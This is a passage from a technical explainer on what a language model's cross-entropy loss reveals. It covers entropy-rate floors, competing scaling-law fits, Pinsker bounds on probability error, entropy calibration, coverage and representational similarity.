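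The two rows for C4 conflict. In the tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Base, a much larger model than those in De Giuli's fits, had a loss of 0.60 bits per byte, which is below all four fitted floors, despite having less context. The two studies sampled C4 differently, and GLM-4.5-Base may have been trained on some of these pages, which date from 2019. The more likely explanation is that the fitted floors include the limitations of models with only 1 to 8 billion parameters. They estimate how well those models could do with more context, and should not be treated as the optimum for a larger model.

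C4 has only one entropy rate, so the text can't explain why its four estimated floors differ. Unit conversion may explain some of the difference. The model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, which performed worse than the others, has the lowest floor in bits per character (0.71) but the highest in nats per token. Those two published values imply about 5.5 characters per token, while the original study gives a typical range of 4 to 5. At 5 characters per token, the floor would be 0.78 bits per character.

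The same researchers reported floors of 0.59 for educational web pages and 0.46 for recent ones, but their models had about nine times as much context on the recent pages, roughly 4,800 bytes instead of 512. The lower floor therefore doesn't mean that recent pages are inherently more predictable.

### Two curves through the same losses

The choice of curve can matter more than any of these differences. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list losses on the August 2026 pages for models from the DataDecide collection, which had trained on C4. Each value is an average over three training runs, in nats per byte. The table compares the five largest sizes with two curves fitted by least squares, each with three free constants. With N in billions of parameters, they are

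$$0.3314+0.1897\,N^{-0.2457}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0742+\frac{4.224}{\ln N+9.45}.$$

| Parameters | Measured loss | Power law | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 million | 0.6882 | 0.6882 | 0.6883 |
| 191 million | 0.6167 | 0.6165 | 0.6163 |
| 372 million | 0.5727 | 0.5733 | 0.5735 |
| 598 million | 0.5472 | 0.5467 | 0.5469 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.5098 | 0.5099 | 0.5098 |
| Floor | unknown | 0.331 | 0.074 |

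Both curves match every measured loss to within 0.001 nats, but the power law's floor is more than four times the logarithmic curve's. If the power law is right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss of 0.334 nats is less than 1% above the floor, so there is almost nothing left to gain on this text. If the logarithmic curve is right, the loss is 4.5 times the floor, and more than three quarters of it is avoidable.

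The family's two smaller models, which the fits leave out, don't settle the question. The power law is closer for the model with 29 million parameters, and the logarithmic curve is closer for the one with 7 million. Even at 10 billion parameters, the two predictions differ by only 0.006 nats, so training larger models would distinguish them only slowly. The power law is the more natural choice because power laws have described the losses of many model families. But those families include only sizes people have trained, and the floor depends on the loss at far larger sizes.

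A floor below every loss measured so far can also later prove wrong. For C4, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention an earlier floor of 0.437 nats per byte, but GLM-4.5-Base's loss on the same test segments was 0.417. Either the floor was too high or the model had memorised part of the test text.

### A lower bound on the excess loss

The excess loss is unknown, but a better predictor gives a lower bound on it. The DataDecide model with 1.28 billion parameters has a loss of 0.510 nats per byte, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.334 on the same pages. If those pages were new to both models, the smaller model's excess loss is at least 0.176 nats per byte, whatever the entropy rate is.

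Combining several models' predictions can reveal avoidable loss even without a stronger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested three models with 9.7 billion parameters each, which differed only in their random seeds and had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. When they took the geometric mean of the models' predicted probabilities and rescaled the results to sum to 1, the loss fell to 0.435. So on average, at least 0.011 nats per byte of each model's loss was avoidable.

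## What a near-optimal loss implies about the model

A small excess loss limits only the model's average error in predicting the next token, on sequences from the source it was tested on. The model can still predict poorly in rare contexts, because they count for little in this average, and small errors can add up when it generates long sequences.

### From excess loss to errors in probability

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a difference in probabilities. If D is the divergence in nats between a true row and a prediction, their total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. No token, and no set of tokens, can then have a predicted probability that is wrong by more than this. The square root is concave, so the bound also holds for averages:

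$$\text{average error in probability}\le\sqrt{\frac{\text{excess loss}}{2}}.$$

If a model's loss exceeds the optimum by 0.001 nats per token, its average error is at most 0.022. Halving this bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

The bound can be fairly tight. In the running example, the model that predicts a 0 after a 0 with probability 0.52 instead of 0.50 has an excess loss of 0.0005 nats. The inequality allows an average error of up to 0.016, and the actual average is 0.012.

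When every sequence has a new source, the gap to Bayes replaces the excess loss, and the distance is measured from the Bayes predictor. The eight-layer transformers with hidden pair labels had a gap of about 0.002 bits after 1,024 tokens, so their predictions at that point were on average within 0.026 of the Bayes predictor's.

The excess loss also limits how often large errors occur. Divergences are never negative, so the share of positions with a divergence of at least d can't exceed the excess loss divided by d. With an excess of 0.001 nats, at most 1% of positions can have a divergence of 0.1 nats or more.

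### Errors in rare contexts

Suppose we add a third token, "!", to the running example. It appears about once in 10,000 tokens, and a 1 always follows it. The table describes a model that has learned the common contexts well but not this one. (It ignores the tiny change that the new token makes to the other rows.)

| Context | Share of positions | True probability of a 1 | Model's probability of a 1 | Divergence (nats) | Contribution to excess loss |
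|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| ! | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The total excess loss is 0.0006 nats, which is near-optimal by any of the usual criteria. But after "!" the model assigns a higher probability to a 0 than to a 1, although a 0 never occurs there. These predictions are useless, yet they add only a fifth as much to the loss as the model's harmless error after a 0.

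The average loss would be a poor way to find the problem. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 nats at three standard errors takes almost 90 million test tokens on this source. A per-context report of KL divergence would show the problem the first time "!" appears in a test sequence. If there are too many contexts to list, the report can give those with the highest divergence and the share above some threshold. On a source with a million equally common contexts, for example, an excess loss of 0.01 nats could come from 10,000 contexts that each have a divergence of 1 nat.

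Errors of this kind are expected when a model estimates each row separately. With a ten-token vocabulary, the earlier approximation gives a row an expected divergence of 0.1 nats after 45 training examples of its context, and 0.001 nats after 4,500. Falling back on shorter contexts reduces the error when rows resemble each other, as in the hierarchical sources of *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, but increases it in a rare context whose row differs from the others.

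### How the excess adds up over a sequence

The KL divergence between the distributions of whole sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at all positions, so an excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this bound is uninformative, as it is for any sequence of 2,000 tokens or more at the same excess per token.

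The same 10 nats hardly matter for compression. Mazor and colleagues prove that a model can be turned into a compressor whose average output exceeds the entropy by at most the model's total excess loss plus 2 bits. Ten nats are 14.4 bits, so the compressed file is on average at most 16.4 bits longer than the entropy. For 10,000 tokens of the running example, which have an entropy of about 8,930 bits, this adds at most about 0.2%.

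Pinsker's inequality fails here partly because the source and the model really do have very different distributions over long sequences. For the model that predicts 0.52, someone who counts how often a 0 follows a 0 can guess whether a sequence came from the source or the model with about 56% accuracy at 100 tokens and about 94% at 10,000. But the generated sequences aren't noticeably worse. However long they get, they contain 62.5% zeros instead of 61.5%, because each error soon stops affecting later tokens.

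Training on longer sequences also provides more data. For a source with two free parameters, n training sequences of length H leave an excess of about 1/(nH) nats per token, or 1/n per sequence, whatever the length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general result, that if the model class contains the source, the error of maximum-likelihood training on whole sequences need not grow with their length. The error here is Hellinger distance, which is bounded, unlike KL divergence. For a class of a million models and 100,000 training sequences, the result guarantees with 95% confidence that any quality score between 0 and 1 is on average at most 0.018 lower for generated sequences than for real ones.

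If the class doesn't contain the source, minimising cross-entropy can make generated sequences worse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example with sequences of H bits. Most sequences are fair coin tosses, but one in H consists entirely of 1s, and a label at the start tells the model which kind is coming. The model has one weight θ between 0 and 1. With σ for the logistic function, it predicts a 1 with probability σ(θ) in the rare kind and $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt H)$ in the common kind. For H = 10,000, the extremes compare as follows:

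| θ | Probability of a 1, common kind | Probability of a 1, rare kind | Excess loss per token (nats) | Total variation distance, whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.50 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.73 | 0.00004 | 0.20 |

Training leads to θ = 1, which has the lower loss. With θ = 0, nearly all generated sequences have exactly the right distribution. With θ = 1, sequences of the common kind have 25 extra 1s on average, which is half a standard deviation. The rare sequences dominate the loss because each contributes thousands of nats.

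Jiang and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can produce a model whose squared Hellinger error exceeds the smallest achievable error by a factor proportional to H. For a class of models over two tokens, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that limits this factor to the order of √H. Under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a model from the class can do better in general.

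### Entropy drift in generated text

On a slowly mixing source, a model with a tiny excess loss can still generate text that drifts visibly from the source. The earlier source with two regimes switches between coin tosses and strict alternation with probability 0.001 at each step. Suppose a model is perfect except that it leaves the alternating regime with probability 0.002. Its excess loss is only 0.00015 nats per token, but as it generates text, the share of time it spends on coin tosses gradually rises from half to two thirds. The entropy of its output rises from about 0.35 to 0.47 nats per token, with most of the increase in the first 1,000 tokens.

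*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing the entropy of the text a model generates with its loss on real text. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. The paper found a large mismatch in GPT-2, whose perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own text (3.17 and 4.11 nats per token). It also used Pinsker's inequality to bound the mismatch, but for an excess loss of 0.001 nats, 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 15 nats, which is more than the largest possible entropy.

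Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on four families of open models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text kept rising. Larger models had lower losses, but on Wikipedia articles and stories their entropy rose almost as much. The fitted exponents relating calibration error to model size were about −0.05 for these two datasets and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger would have an error only 11% smaller on the first two but half as large on code.

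The proposed explanation is a simplified theory in which a model goes off course when it generates a token that occurred only once in its training data. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the probability of generating such a token falls with the number m of training tokens as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For code, α = 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the probability barely falls, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens. The theory's agreement with the measurements is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets.

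Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier, reduces the entropy but raises the loss on human text. Instruction tuning, which further trains the model to follow requests, does the same. Cao and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can avoid this trade-off, calibrating the model without raising its loss, if it has a procedure that accurately predicts the entropy of future text. They describe their algorithm as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token.

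A mismatch between a model's loss and the entropy of its output proves that the model has some excess loss, even when the source's entropy rate is unknown, because the two are always equal for the true distribution. A model can also have excess loss when they are equal. In the running example, the unigram model ignores context, but its loss and the entropy of its output are both 0.666 nats.

### Coverage of likely outputs

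A model doesn't need to match the distribution of whole sequences if a user can generate N answers and pick out a good one. It only needs to give good answers a reasonable probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a coverage profile for this purpose. At level N, the profile is the share of real outputs whose true probability is at least N times the probability the model gives them, so lower values are better.

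A model can have near-optimal loss even if half of its output is nonsense. For example, a model could toss a fair coin before each text of 1,000 tokens to decide whether to sample from the true distribution or write nonsense. It gives every real text at least half of its true probability, so its excess loss is at most ln 2 nats per text, or about 0.0007 nats per token. Its coverage profile is zero for every N above 2, and the chance that ten samples are all nonsense is 1 in 1,024.

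Cross-entropy gives only a weak guarantee of coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of uncovered outputs at level $N$ is at most the total KL divergence divided by $\ln N-1$. With a total of 10 nats, guaranteeing that at most 10% of outputs are uncovered requires an $N$ of about $10^{44}$. The $N$ actually needed can be far lower. For the 0.52 model on sequences of 10,000 tokens, the bound gives about $7\times10^{21}$, but a direct calculation gives about 7,700.

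They also trained transformers on a graph reasoning task. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage at N = 16 was about the same for all three lengths tested. During training, KL divergence fell steadily but coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence wasn't always the best for repeated attempts.

Their main theorem explains why next-token training can still achieve good coverage. It assumes that the model class contains the source and that training exactly maximizes the likelihood on independent examples. The uncovered share then falls with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the complexity of the class but not explicitly on sequence length.

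A biased coin shows why coverage can be easier to learn than a low loss. If the probability of a 1 is 0.001, there is a 61% chance that 500 training tosses contain no 1s. The maximum-likelihood model then assigns probability zero to a 1, so its expected loss is infinite, but it still covers all but 0.1% of outcomes.

The assumption of exact maximisation matters because, as Chen and colleagues prove for a class of linear models, ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce poor coverage that worsens with sequence length. In their analysis, rescaling the gradients removes the dependence on sequence length.

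### Tests that examine k tokens at a time

A small excess loss guarantees that short stretches of generated text are close to real ones. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider tests that receive a real prefix followed by k tokens, either real or generated, and output 0 or 1. A test's advantage is the difference between its average outputs on real and generated tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the advantage is at most $\sqrt{kE/2}$, where E is the excess loss per token. For E = 0.001 nats and k = 10, the bound is about 0.07, regardless of document length.

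Their main theorem applies to recurrent networks, which keep a running state as Mamba does, and to tests that recurrent networks of limited size and running time can carry out. It doesn't require the excess loss to be small. Suppose a test flags blocks of k tokens as generated with advantage a. Multiplying the model's probability of each flagged block by $e^{-a}$ and rescaling lowers the loss per token by at least $a^2/(4k)$. A somewhat larger network can contain both the original model and the test, so it can achieve this reduction. Therefore, if the best network of that larger size lowers the loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, no test within the limits has an advantage above ε.

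With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the required improvement is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, at most about 2,800 for a two-token alphabet. So if the experimenter picks a starting size at random from a large enough range, training at that size and the next one suffices with probability 0.9, even if the experimenter doesn't know which tests exist.

The network's size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. However, its running time can grow exponentially, and for k = 10 and ε = 0.1 the stated bound is on the order of $10^{4000}$, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible expected loss within the limits, and gives no estimate of how much data that takes. It therefore shows what loss minimisation can achieve in principle for recurrent networks.

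A model can meet this guarantee and still show entropy drift, because each test starts from a real prefix. On the source with two regimes, a test on ten tokens can detect the faulty switching probability with an advantage of only about 0.005. The drift becomes large only after the model has continued from its own output for hundreds of tokens.

### Equal loss and different mechanisms

Cross-entropy depends only on a model's predictions, so models that compute the same predictions in different ways have the same loss. When the chains come from a finite pool, a model may retrieve stored transition-matrix rows or estimate them from the sequence. A near-optimal loss per character doesn't prove that a model uses earlier tokens, since a unigram model over long tokens can achieve it.

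Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the vectors from which a model calculates its final scores. If two models make exactly the same predictions and their vectors are varied enough, a linear map converts one model's vectors into the other's. If the predictions are only very close, there may not be even an approximate linear map. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that become ever more certain of the same tokens. The KL divergence between the two models tends to zero, but their vectors stay fixed and no linear map converts one set into the other.

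The construction relies on nearly certain predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if the predicted probabilities have a lower bound, a small KL divergence does limit how different the vectors can be. Even for Markov sources without very rare transitions, this result requires sufficiently varied vectors, which is possible only if the vocabulary has more tokens than the vectors have entries. A model with ten tokens and vectors of length 32 doesn't meet that condition, so even identical predictions leave part of each vector undetermined. The results also concern only the final vectors, and earlier layers can differ in other ways.

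### Moving to another source

A model with near-optimal loss on one source can have a much higher excess loss on another source that has the same rows but visits the contexts in different proportions. If "!" made up a tenth of all tokens instead of one in 10,000, the model in the table above would have an excess loss of about 0.1 nats instead of 0.0006. As long as the rows stay the same, the excess grows by at most the largest factor by which any context becomes more common.

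If the rows change, as in the permuted-label test, no such limit exists. The encoding of the input tokens can also affect how well a model adapts. Lepage and colleagues found that a more elaborate encoding of the states made transformers' predictions more robust on Markov chains with structures unseen in training.
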